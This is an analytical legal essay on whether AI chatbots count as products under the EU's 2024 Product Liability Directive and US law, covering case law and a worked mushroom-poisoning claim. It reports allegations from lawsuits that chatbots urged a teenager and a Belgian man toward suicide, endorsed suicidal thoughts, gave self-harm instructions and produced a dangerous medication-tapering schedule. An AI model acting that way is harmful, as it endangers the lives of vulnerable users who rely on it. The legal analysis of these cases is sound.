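# The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive and whether AI chatbots are products

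## Why a book is not a product, and why chatbots reopen the question

Product liability law makes the companies behind consumer goods pay for injuries those goods cause. Courts and legislatures built it around physical things such as cars, power tools and insecticides. AI chatbots fit it awkwardly. A company designs and markets a chatbot much as it would any other consumer good, but chatbots do harm mostly through words, and courts in both the United States and the European Union have refused to treat the words in a publication as a product.

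### Strict liability and fault

Most injury claims rest on fault-based liability, under which the defendant pays only if it was careless or broke a legal duty. Strict product liability drops that condition: a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, however careful it was. Suppose the handle of a new kettle snaps and the boiling water scalds the owner. In a fault-based claim the owner has to show what the manufacturer did wrong, perhaps that it skipped a strength test, and the evidence for that sits in the manufacturer's files. In a strict liability claim the owner needs to show only that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn. A spotless inspection record is no defence. (Someone who spills water from a perfectly sound kettle still recovers nothing.)

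The usual economic justification for strict product liability is that a manufacturer can spread the cost of accidents across all its sales, while an injured customer can rarely prove what went wrong in a factory. The definition of "product" therefore matters a great deal, because a claimant hurt by anything else has to prove fault.

### The mushroom guide

The American case that lawyers cite for excluding books from strict liability is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Putnam, a publisher, had bought copies of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* from a British firm and distributed them in the United States, but had neither written nor edited the book. In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts relied on the book's descriptions to decide what was safe to eat, became critically ill, and needed liver transplants. They alleged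 that the book was misleading about how to identify the most deadly species. The trial court ruled for Putnam without a trial, and the appeals court agreed.

Judge Sneed's opinion distinguishes a book's material and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. It cites the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, whose examples of products (a tire, a chair, a water heater) are all tangible. The court also considered the effect on free speech, since authors who had to pay for every injury, even when they had not been careless, might not write at all. Society tolerates the risk that strict liability will slow innovation in ordinary goods, but the court found the prospect of losing "the latest ideas and theories" much more disturbing.

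The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule covering only instructional books for dangerous activities. The court called that limit illusory because it saw no way to distinguish a book on how to exercise from a book on how to live a good life.

Their better argument compared the mushroom guide to the aeronautical charts pilots use to navigate, which are also information on paper and which several courts had already held to be products. The Ninth Circuit answered that charts are "highly technical tools", comparable to a compass, whereas the mushroom guide was more like a book on how to use a compass. It also suggested, in one sentence, that computer software that fails to yield the result it was designed for "may be another" such tool. A footnote makes the comparison more useful for later cases by explaining that a compass can be defective either because it explodes in someone's hand or because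 it malfunctions and leads its owner over a cliff.

These passages differ in legal weight. The court held that strict product liability does not extend to the ideas and expression in a book, and that a publisher has no duty to check a book's accuracy or to print a warning that nobody has checked it. The discussion of charts helps to explain why the plaintiffs lost, but no chart was in dispute, and the authority for treating charts as products comes from the earlier cases. The remark about software is an aside, since no software was before the court, and by writing "may be" the court committed itself to nothing. The Ninth Circuit was also applying California injury law, which California's own courts are free to read differently.

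### The horseradish column

Thirty years later, a European court reached much the same result in a case about a newspaper. On 31 December 2016, the Austrian *Kronen-Zeitung* ran a column by a member of a religious order with expertise in herbal medicine, recommending poultices of grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The printed treatment time was two to five hours, but it should have been two to five minutes. One reader kept the poultice on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused severe pain, and she sued the publisher. After two lower courts rejected her claim, the Austrian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law, whether the newspaper was a defective product.

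The EU's 1985 product liability directive governed the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *VI v KRONE* (2021) quotes the directive's definition of a product as "all movables", plus electricity, and its rule that a product is defective when it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. The court's press summary, *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), sets out the reasoning. Whether a product is defective depends on its inherent characteristics, including its presentation and use. The horseradish advice was a service, and the newspaper was merely its medium. Because the advice had nothing to do with the newspaper's presentation or use, it was not one of the newspaper's characteristics, so the newspaper was not defective. The directive did not cover services, which in the court's view called for separate legislation.

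Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, agrees with the court but thinks the publisher might well have been strictly liable if the ink or paper had caused the skin reaction. He also argues that the 1985 directive did not cover software at all, even a faulty heating program that burned down a house, because a program is not a movable.

Both courts separated the carrier from the message and refused to treat a wrong message as a defect in the carrier. The Ninth Circuit was concerned with what strict liability would do to the exchange of ideas, whereas the CJEU interpreted a statute and did not rely on freedom of expression. The CJEU said that fault-based claims might still be available under other rules, while the Ninth Circuit, citing the First Amendment (the free-speech clause of the US Constitution), rejected the negligence claim against the publisher as well.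 The EU legislature could therefore change the European result by redefining "product", but an American legislature that did the same would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

### What changes with a chatbot

The Winter question, as applied to chatbots, is whether harm done by what a chatbot says is harm done by a product, or by ideas and information that strict product liability does not reach. It has three parts, and a claimant needs a favourable answer to each:

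- Is a chatbot a product?
- If it is, does harm that comes through its words count as harm done by that product?
- Does free speech bar the claim anyway?

The answers are fairly easy for a printed book, because the paper and the ideas have separate origins. A chatbot's words come out of the software itself. If a chatbot tells a user that a deadly mushroom is edible, a court could draw on *Winter* to describe that as bad information, like the encyclopedia, or as a malfunction, like the compass that leads its owner over a cliff. The *Winter* court also pointed injured readers towards older claims such as misrepresentation, but those are easiest to apply when a person made the statement, and with a chatbot there may be no such person.

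### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, a federal trial court, took up all three parts in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Character Technologies runs Character A.I., an app on which users talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities and others. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after one of the characters urged him to come home to it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on similar technology.

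The defendants argued that Character A.I. was a service, not a product. Florida's strict liability law follows the same section of the Restatement as *Winter*, which lists examples but does not define "product". The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, relying on cases about video games, films and *Dungeons & Dragons* rather than on *Winter*. It also noted that courts were split over social media platforms. To decide the question, it relied on a Florida trial court's decision about the ride-hailing company Lyft. A person hit by a Lyft driver had claimed that the app distracted the driver, and the judge held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea expressed in it.

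Garcia made both kinds of allegation in her complaint. She objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide. She also alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms such as stuttering. The court held that Character A.I. was a product so far as her claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

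That settles product status for design claims, but the court still had to address the fact that the harm came from conversations. It did so in one sentence, saying that the harmful interactions "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This is the weakest step in the ruling, since almost anything a chatbot says is possible only because of some design choice, including the choice of training data. A broad reading of the sentence would therefore eliminate the exception for ideas and expression, while a narrower one, limited to features such as age checks, would offer little to an adult who received wrong information.

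The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. In its motion, quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, it said that courts had "consistently" dismissed similar claims against media and technology companies, including claims over a minor's suicide. The judge allowed the company to assert its users' rights but found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Barrett wondered whether a human being makes any expressive choice when a platform hands decisions about content to an AI tool. The court was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation that filed a brief supporting the company's request for an immediate appeal, calls this analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies,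 Inc*.

The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, where a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the others proceed, including negligence, on the ground that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. No jury tested the allegations. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed "in principle" in January 2026 to settle this and other families' suits. The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The ruling is therefore one trial judge's preliminary decision, which other courts may follow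 or ignore. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats it as an extension of the design-centred reasoning that courts had already applied to social media.

### The cases and proposals of 2026

Much of the litigation has since moved to California and now targets OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the California Superior Court coordinated a group of suits against the company in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve suits. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs in one suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*,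 plead strict liability, arguing that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Despite the proceeding's title, the order only coordinates how the cases are managed and does not decide that ChatGPT is a product.

Two other rulings in spring 2026 also do not settle that point. In March a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. That verdict was based on fault, and SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* criticises the court for declining to extend product liability to social media. On 13 April a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide, but the argument he rejected concerned a parallel case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

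Free speech is again in dispute in a Florida federal suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

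Two suits over medical advice resemble the mushroom guide case much more closely. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive. Both suits concern the content of the advice, so the distinction in *Garcia* is less helpful. A court would have to decide whether a wrong tapering schedule is a defect in the software or an idea expressed by it.

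Congress could settle at least whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify them as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. Senators from both parties have also pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The American Law Institute, the body of judges, lawyers and scholars that writes the Restatements, has been working since 2024 on principles of civil liability for AI. Those principles will not bind courts, but courts could still rely on them, as the court in *Winter* relied on the nonbinding list of tires and chairs.

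Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability directive. It keeps the principle of liability without fault but widens the concept of a product to include software, part of what Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, calls "a complete overhaul" of the old law. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to the International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive*.

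## Where the directive separates software from information and services

Article 4(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines a product as "all movables", which "includes electricity, digital manufacturing files, raw materials and software". Naming software ends the doubt that Mantrov raised about the 1985 directive. However, no article defines software or marks where a program ends and the information it displays begins. A court has to turn to the recitals for that, the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles.

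### What the recitals add

Recital 13 lists operating systems, firmware, computer programs, applications and AI systems as examples of software. Under the same recital, software is a product whether it sits on the user's own device or runs on the provider's servers and reaches the user over a network (software as a service). Article 4(7) also covers products that a company supplies free of charge in the course of its business. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply non-commercially, but under recital 14 such software usually loses the exemption if users provide personal data in exchange for it.

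Under Recital 13, information is not "to be considered a product", so product liability should not apply to the content of digital files, such as media files and e-books, or to "the mere source code of software". The mention of source code is puzzling, since all software depends on it. Wagner concludes that the exclusion cannot apply when a company distributes the software itself, and suggests limiting it to what the Commission's 2022 proposal called "pure information".

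Under Recital 16, an ordinary digital file is not a product, but a digital manufacturing file is, because it contains the functional information that lets a machine such as a 3D printer make a physical object. If an error in a manufacturing file causes a printed bicycle helmet to shatter, the file's developer can be liable. A PDF explaining how to make the same helmet by hand would be ordinary information.

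Under recital 17, the directive does not cover services, except for related services that a product's manufacturer controls, which count as components of that product. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The recital's examples include a voice assistant, a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge, and the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. The navigation example is relevant to chatbots because traffic data are information.

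### The legal weight of the information exclusion

The information exclusion appears in recital 13 but not in the articles, and recitals are not binding. The CJEU has long held that a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot justify departing from its wording. A chatbot company therefore cannot use recital 13 to exclude AI software from Article 4(1). It can still argue that the recital shows what the legislature meant by "software", and that this meaning does not include the text a program produces.

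Claimants also rely on recital 13, the only place that says AI systems are software and software as a service is a product, so neither side gains much by attacking recitals in general. The exclusion of information would probably apply even without the recital, because in *KRONE* the CJEU held that the horseradish advice fell outside the old directive, which had no such passage.

Member states cannot settle the point, since Article 3 forbids them to adopt rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's. The CJEU will have to interpret "software" and has not yet ruled. The directive covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

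### Who uses a chatbot?

The most detailed attempt to apply these provisions to chatbots is *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) by the European Law Institute, an independent legal research body whose earlier proposals influenced the directive. The institute reports that the drafters deliberately left "software" undefined. It says the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not help, because that act defines software as computer code but does not separate products from services.

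The institute approaches the problem by comparing a car dealer with a taxi company. A dealer supplies a product, which the buyer then drives, whereas a taxi company uses the car itself and supplies a service. For software, the institute proposes four criteria for deciding who the user is:

- Who decides to use this particular software for the task, instead of some other means?
- Who determines when, how often and in what circumstances it runs?
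- Who enters the prompts, commands or other input?
- Who has the primary role in overseeing and assessing the output?

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice runs the software themselves, choosing when to use it and what to enter, so the provider has supplied a product. When a bank runs a customer's details through a credit-scoring program, the bank controls when and how the program is used, so the bank is the user and the customer receives a service.

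The criterion about checking the output fits consumer chatbots poorly. People often ask a chatbot because they cannot judge the answer themselves, and describing these users as its supervisors helps the company argue that they made the decision to act. The other three criteria point clearly to the customer.

The institute's rationale for its test is that manufacturers normally part with a product before anyone uses it and so can remove defects in advance. This is also hard to apply to chatbots, because the provider keeps running and changing the software while people use it. The institute acknowledges the problem and offers its test only tentatively, until the CJEU rules.

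### Two other routes to the provider

If a court classed a chatbot as a service, the institute sees two other ways to hold the provider liable. One relies on *Veedfald* (2001), in which a Danish health authority made a defective fluid for flushing a donor kidney and used it in its own hospitals. The CJEU held that the authority had put the fluid into circulation even though it had never sold it. The new directive adopts that result by treating anyone who makes a product for their own use as a manufacturer.

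A company that builds a language model and uses it to deliver a service could therefore be liable as the model's manufacturer, but a company that uses somebody else's model would not be. The CJEU likewise did not impose product liability on a French hospital for a defective heated mattress made by another firm. The European Law Institute is unsure whether the CJEU would apply *Veedfald* where software and service are closely interwoven. Wagner is more confident and cites *Veedfald* to support the view that the directive applies even if a program stays with its manufacturer and only processes the user's data.

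The remaining route starts from the app on the user's phone, which is clearly software. The service behind it might be a related service, because the app would be useless without it. The institute wonders whether this is too far-fetched. Wagner (2025), in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*, takes the idea more seriously. Because a service connected only to software can now fall within the directive, he expects far-reaching consequences for large language models such as ChatGPT.

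### Displayed, generated and selected content

Even if a chatbot is a product, the question remains whether its words count as information. The institute addresses this with numbered illustrations. In illustration 5, a lonely user turns to a companion chatbot, which strongly suggests suicide as a solution, and the user is badly injured in an attempt. The institute treats the chatbot as a product. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) describes a similar real case in Europe, in which a Belgian man killed himself after a chatbot convinced him to sacrifice himself to reduce his carbon footprint.

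The next three examples move the horseradish poultice recipe to a social media platform that uses its own AI system. In illustration 7, the system shows a user an old post that gives the treatment time as eight hours instead of eight minutes. A person made the mistake and the system displayed the post unchanged, so the institute would give the platform the same protection as a book publisher. In illustration 8, the system writes the recipe itself from various sources and gives the time as eight hours. Because the software's own functionality caused the injury, the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective AI system.

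Illustration 9 is an intermediate case. Several people have posted the recipe with the correct time, but the system shows only the post with the wrong time because a training error makes it favor the longest treatment. The institute again attributes the injury to the software, even though a person wrote every word the user read.

Illustrations 7 and 9 may be hard to tell apart in practice, since an algorithm selects the post in both and the difference is whether the selection went wrong. A chatbot that searches the web could produce any of the three situations by quoting the only page it finds, picking the worst of five pages, or merging several pages into an answer that none of them contains.

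### The argument for including chatbot answers

Put together, the directive's text and the institute's analysis support the following argument:

1. Software is a product, and AI systems are software.
2. A chatbot on the provider's servers is still software and not a service, because the customer is the one using it.
3. The information exclusion covers content that already exists and that software merely stores or displays.
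4. A chatbot's answer does not exist until the software runs, so producing it is part of the software's operation.
5. If a user foreseeably relies on the answer, the resulting harm is still harm done by the software.

If all five premises hold, harm from a chatbot's answer is harm from a product, and the claimant can then try to prove a defect and causation. The first premise is secure. The second is only slightly weaker, because recital 13 expressly includes software as a service and most of the institute's criteria favour the claimant. The serious disagreement is about the information exclusion.

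Clemens Danda, a researcher at the German Aerospace Center, argues for a narrow exclusion in the opening chapter of Ebers, Gsell and colleagues' *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (2025). In his view, it covers only content that people create directly for other people to consume. Applying *KRONE* strictly to software would oddly separate a harmful output from the faulty program that generated it. Danda argues that the express inclusion of AI would mean little if it did not extend to what AI systems produce. He adds that the line between text for machines and text for people is fading, since a language model in a robot may both plan the robot's actions and talk to the people around it.

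The reasoning in *KRONE* also helps claimants, because the court found that the horseradish advice was not one of the newspaper's characteristics, whereas answering questions is a chatbot's main characteristic.

### The argument that generated text is still information

The opposing reading relies on the literal wording of recital 13, under which information is not a product. The recital makes no exception for machine-produced information and lists media files and e-books only as examples. As Bertuzzi anticipated, AI companies could rely on *KRONE* to argue that a model's harmful output is information. They could add that text, unlike a faulty heating program, harms nobody until a person reads it, believes it and chooses to act.

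Wagner gives this side its best scholarly support. He argues that the directive covers neither a smartphone app that gives wrong advice about edible mushrooms nor an e-book that repeats the mistake in *KRONE*, and he cites *Winter* in support. He repeated the example in 2025, but he does not specify whether the app displays a stored text or generates an answer. If it displays a stored text, the European Law Institute would agree with him, so the two positions are closer than they appear.

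The point about human choice would also exclude things the directive covers. A driver chooses whether to follow a navigation system, yet recital 17 treats the traffic data behind the route as a component of a product. A smoke alarm protects people only by informing them, and under recital 33 a failure to do so is relevant to whether the alarm is defective. The institute cites a 2020 study by Wendehorst and Duller, which proposed that a person's foreseeable reaction to software should count as part of the software's operation. The study made an exception for risks that come merely from displayed content, such as a recommendation in a video.

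Danda's test is less favorable to claimants than his general argument. It asks whether the output has a purely technical use, whether software generated it without a human contribution, and whether a person has relevant influence over how it is used. A chatbot's advice to a consumer meets the second condition, but the consumer reads it and decides what to do. Danda answers in part that people used to relying on AI check its output less carefully. But he finds the case for liability most convincing for safety-critical systems and those with minimal human supervision, and a general-purpose chatbot advising an adult is not an obvious example of either.

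On balance the inclusive reading is stronger, because it gives effect to both halves of recital 13. Under it, the exclusion would still cover e-books, videos and stored articles, whereas the opposing reading would leave most of the harm that many chatbots are likely to cause outside the directive. But the CJEU could adopt either reading without contradicting Article 4(1).

A German court has rejected the argument that a company's chatbot is a third party, according to DLA Piper (2026). The case was not about product liability, and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Still, the decision suggests that companies will have trouble presenting their chatbots' statements as someone else's content.

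### The same mushroom advice in five forms

Suppose someone dies after following advice that the death cap, a deadly mushroom, is safe to eat. Whether the directive covers the family's claim depends on how the person received the advice.

- In a printed guide, the paper is a movable but the advice is not one of its characteristics. The publisher is not liable under the directive, which is also how *Winter* came out.
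- An e-book leads to the same result, since recital 13 names e-books among its examples of excluded content.
- An app that displays a stored guide is itself a product, but it has faithfully reproduced an author's mistake. Wagner's example and the institute's illustration 7 both point to no liability. That would change if a bug attached the description of an edible species to a photograph of the death cap, because the software would then have malfunctioned.
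- If a chatbot generates the advice, the institute's illustration 8 points to liability, provided that the family can prove the other elements of the claim. A court that read the information exclusion broadly would reject the claim at the outset.
- A human adviser who consults a chatbot provides a service, so a claim against the adviser would need another basis, such as fault. The chatbot's manufacturer could still be liable for its software. The institute reaches that conclusion about the developer of a cancer-detection system that a hospital uses. If the adviser's firm had built the chatbot itself, *Veedfald* might make the firm liable as a manufacturer too.

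The directive covers a false sentence in a chatbot's answer but not the same sentence in a stored guide. The best justification for this difference is that the chatbot company has more control over the error. It designs and tests the process that writes the answers, whereas the developer of the guide app could prevent the error only by checking the author's work, a duty that the court in *Winter* refused to place on publishers. Wagner says the directive's basic principle is that liability should follow control, and that principle supports including generated advice more than his mushroom example might suggest.

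### Could US law adopt the EU definition?

European product liability law came largely from the United States. According to Wagner, Hans-Claudius Taschner, the Commission official behind the 1985 directive, drew heavily on the opinions of the California judge Roger Traynor. EU law in this field has often followed US principles, according to a practitioners' note on Mondaq, which leaves open whether US law will now adopt some or all of the new directive's principles. The AI LEAD Act comes closest to proposing this.

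Courts could partly extend product liability to chatbots without legislation. The third Restatement, published in 1998, defines a product as tangible personal property but extends the rules to other things if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. This test resembles the European Law Institute's comparison of chatbots with cars and taxis. The European Law Institute notes that the third Restatement is not widely accepted, but also that American courts no longer rule out treating software as a product. The American Law Institute's advisers discussed a draft on the boundary between products and services in June 2026.

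In an article for the transatlantic policy institute CEPA, Julia Smakman of Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute sees *Garcia* as a sign that American courts may be rethinking their earlier view of software. They have more freedom to do so than European judges, who cannot adjust rules to fill gaps. Britain lags behind both because its 1987 consumer protection statute still applies only to tangible objects.

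Even if Congress copied the definition in Article 4(1), American claimants would still face obstacles such as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of other people's content. The EU's Digital Services Act has a comparable exemption for hosting. The institute distinguishes displaying content from generating or selecting it partly to avoid a conflict with that exemption.

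American courts disagree about how to treat a platform's selection of posts. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to separate Meta's algorithm from the posts it distributed, while other courts have treated a platform's filtering of posts as the platform's own speech. The second approach helps claimants get past Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, but it also strengthens the company's First Amendment defence.

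## What an injured chatbot user must prove

Even if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product and that its answers are not excluded information, an injured user still has to find a liable company and prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. In an invented example, Anna photographs a mushroom in a wood and asks a chatbot whether she can eat it. The chatbot identifies it as an edible species, but it is a death cap, and Anna survives only because she receives a liver transplant. An American company developed the chatbot, and a Dutch garden retailer sells it across the EU under its own brand.

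### Who pays

Anna can sue both companies. Article 4(10) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops or produces a product, has it made, or puts their own name or trademark on it. The retailer is therefore a manufacturer even if its staff have never seen the code. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same conclusion about companies that sell AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) under their own brand. Under Article 12, Anna can claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost.

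A court might instead treat the American model as a component of the retailer's assistant. The developer would still be liable for a defective component, but Article 11(1)(f) would let it escape liability if the retailer's design caused the defect. For example, if the retailer had added a hidden instruction to always name one species and never express doubt, the developer could argue that this instruction made the assistant dangerous.

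Under Article 8(2), a company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies somebody else's model outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the result commercially. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a substantial modification must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must change or increase the danger. Retraining a general chatbot on foragers' forum posts and selling it as a mushroom expert would probably qualify. Wagner would count any modification that affects safety as substantial. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it did not affect, but this is hard with a language model because retraining can change its answers on unrelated subjects.

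Because the developer is outside the EU, Article 8(1)(c) also makes liable any importer and any authorised representative, meaning someone in the EU with a written mandate to act for the developer. They are liable even though they may have had no influence over the software. Wagner explains that the aim is to give the victim a defendant in Europe, although the victim can recover only what that defendant can pay. If a foreign company supplies a chatbot directly to European users over the internet, there may be no separate importer. Ordinary resellers are liable only if they are asked to identify a responsible company in the EU or their own supplier and fail to do so within a month.

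### Open-source models

Article 2(2) exempts non-commercial open-source software. Under recital 14, uploading such software to a public repository does not normally count as putting it on the market, and supply by a non-profit organisation is in principle not commercial. A volunteer who published a free mushroom model would therefore owe Anna nothing under the directive. Wagner describes the exemption as a privilege for a group of people rather than for a type of software. If the Dutch retailer had built its assistant on the volunteer's model, the retailer would be liable for the model's defects under recital 15, while the volunteer would remain exempt.

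It is less clear whether a company is exempt if it gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. Recital 14 does not mention supply for publicity, but a free release that serves a company's business looks commercial. The company would also have to show that its model is open source, since the recital requires that users can freely use, modify and redistribute the software.

### Which losses count

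Article 6 covers death and personal injury, among other damage. Anna's hospital treatment cost €90,000 and she lost €18,000 in earnings. Both losses follow from her injury, so both count in full. If her health insurer paid the hospital, it can claim that amount in her place. For pain and suffering she receives whatever national law allows, say €40,000, which brings the total to €148,000. The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's liability, but the new one does not.

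Suppose Anna had also asked the chatbot where to invest her savings, and lost €15,000 on the shares it recommended. She could not recover that money under the directive, even if the investment advice was as wrong as the mushroom advice, because the loss did not follow from an injury or from damage to property or data. The European Law Institute gives flawed investment software as an example of this kind of pure economic loss. Anna would need a claim in contract or a fault-based claim, and her contracts may not help. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear the losses themselves.

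Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised, which under recital 21 means medically certified damage that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. Clinical depression after months with a companion chatbot could qualify, but ordinary anxiety or distress would not. The European Law Institute warns that this definition may be narrower than the concept of injury in some national laws.

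Damage to property counts unless the owner uses the property exclusively for work. The rule for data is stricter. A user could claim the cost of recovering family photographs that an AI agent had deleted, but not the cost of recovering files also used for work. A leak that leaves the data intact does not count. Wagner expects data claims to matter little in practice, because people can often restore files from a backup and the remaining loss is rarely financial.

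### When a wrong answer is a defect

Anna must next show that the assistant lacked the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Her own expectations are irrelevant. Usefulness is generally irrelevant too, so an assistant would not generally be defective for refusing every question about mushrooms. An app sold specifically to detect poisonous species could be defective if it failed to detect them, because Article 7 considers whether a product meant to prevent harm fails to do so.

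Several other circumstances listed in Article 7 would help her. Advertising the assistant as a companion for country walks raises expectations that an office tool would not. Foreseeable use also counts, and under recital 31 it includes misuse that is not unreasonable, such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A ban on foraging questions in the terms of use would therefore give little protection to a retailer that could foresee them. The retailer also could not excuse itself by showing that the assistant had picked up the mistake from other users after its release, because under recital 32 a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Article 7 also refers to the needs of the intended users, so a companion chatbot for teenagers has to be safer than one for adults.

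Under recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, which weakens any defence based on the retailer's notice, shown under every conversation, that AI can make mistakes. A product must be as safe as the public is entitled to expect, and a manufacturer cannot lower that standard just by announcing that its product falls short. A general notice also gives Anna no way to tell which answer is dangerous. Warnings still have some relevance because labelling and instructions are part of a product's presentation, and the European Law Institute thinks the directive does not entirely resolve the issue. If the assistant had told Anna never to rely on a photograph when deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom, a court might well have found the answer safe enough. Under Article 15, a clause excluding liability has no effect against her.

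One wrong answer does not prove a defect either. The European Law Institute stresses that the standard is not absolute safety and that software errors are largely unavoidable. But Anna does not have to find a flaw in the code, because a court can judge software by how it behaves. If her expert submits the same photograph and question 200 times and the assistant calls the mushroom edible 14 times (7%), that is far better evidence than one screenshot. If a competitor's chatbot makes the mistake only once in 200 attempts, Anna can argue that a lower error rate was achievable, although under Article 7(3) the existence of a better product is not enough by itself to prove a defect. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, so national courts will have to decide how often a chatbot may make a potentially fatal mistake.

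### Weighing risks against benefits

Courts disagree about how to decide what level of safety people are entitled to expect. Wagner argues that for design defects they should compare the risk with the cost of reducing it, because ordinary people have no specific expectations of many products, and a judge who asks what they are *entitled* to expect must still decide which precautions are worth taking. Germany's Federal Court of Justice weighs risks against benefits in design cases, but France's Cour de cassation has refused to do so for medicines. The European Law Institute regards the question as open until the CJEU decides it.

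Suppose that making the assistant refuse all questions about eating wild mushrooms would cost €300,000 a year, including the value of the correct answers users would lose. If the refusal would prevent five poisonings as serious as Anna's, it would avoid €740,000 of harm (5 × €148,000), and leaving it out would be a defect. If the refusal cost €2 million, leaving it out would not be a defect by the same calculation, though a court that relied on public expectations alone could still find for Anna.

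The result also depends on which benefits the court counts. The retailer will want to count all the assistant's benefits, while Anna will count only the benefit of answering this kind of question. Her comparison is more sensible, because the retailer could have blocked these questions without withdrawing the rest of the product.

Weighing costs in this way brings strict product liability closer to fault-based liability, and Wagner calls the result a hybrid. Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, such as one exploding bottle in a batch, where the claimant only has to show that the bottle departs from its specification. Users of a chatbot generally share the same model, so most of their claims will concern its design.

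### Getting the evidence

Anna must prove damage, defect and causation, but the companies hold much of the evidence. Article 9 therefore entitles her to disclosure once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her saved conversation, the hospital report and the 200 trials should be enough. She could then ask for the companies' own tests on mushroom questions and for earlier complaints. Under recital 42, the companies may also have to compile new documents from the evidence they hold. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets, so she is unlikely to obtain all the training data. The companies can also request relevant evidence from her, such as her other conversations about mushrooms.

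Article 10 also requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations:

| What the court presumes | What triggers the presumption | Example from Anna's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The retailer withholds its test results |
| Defect | The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The assistant keeps no logs although a safety law requires them |
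| Defect | An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The assistant calls a death cap edible, if a court considers that obvious |
| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect | Poisoning follows a false identification |
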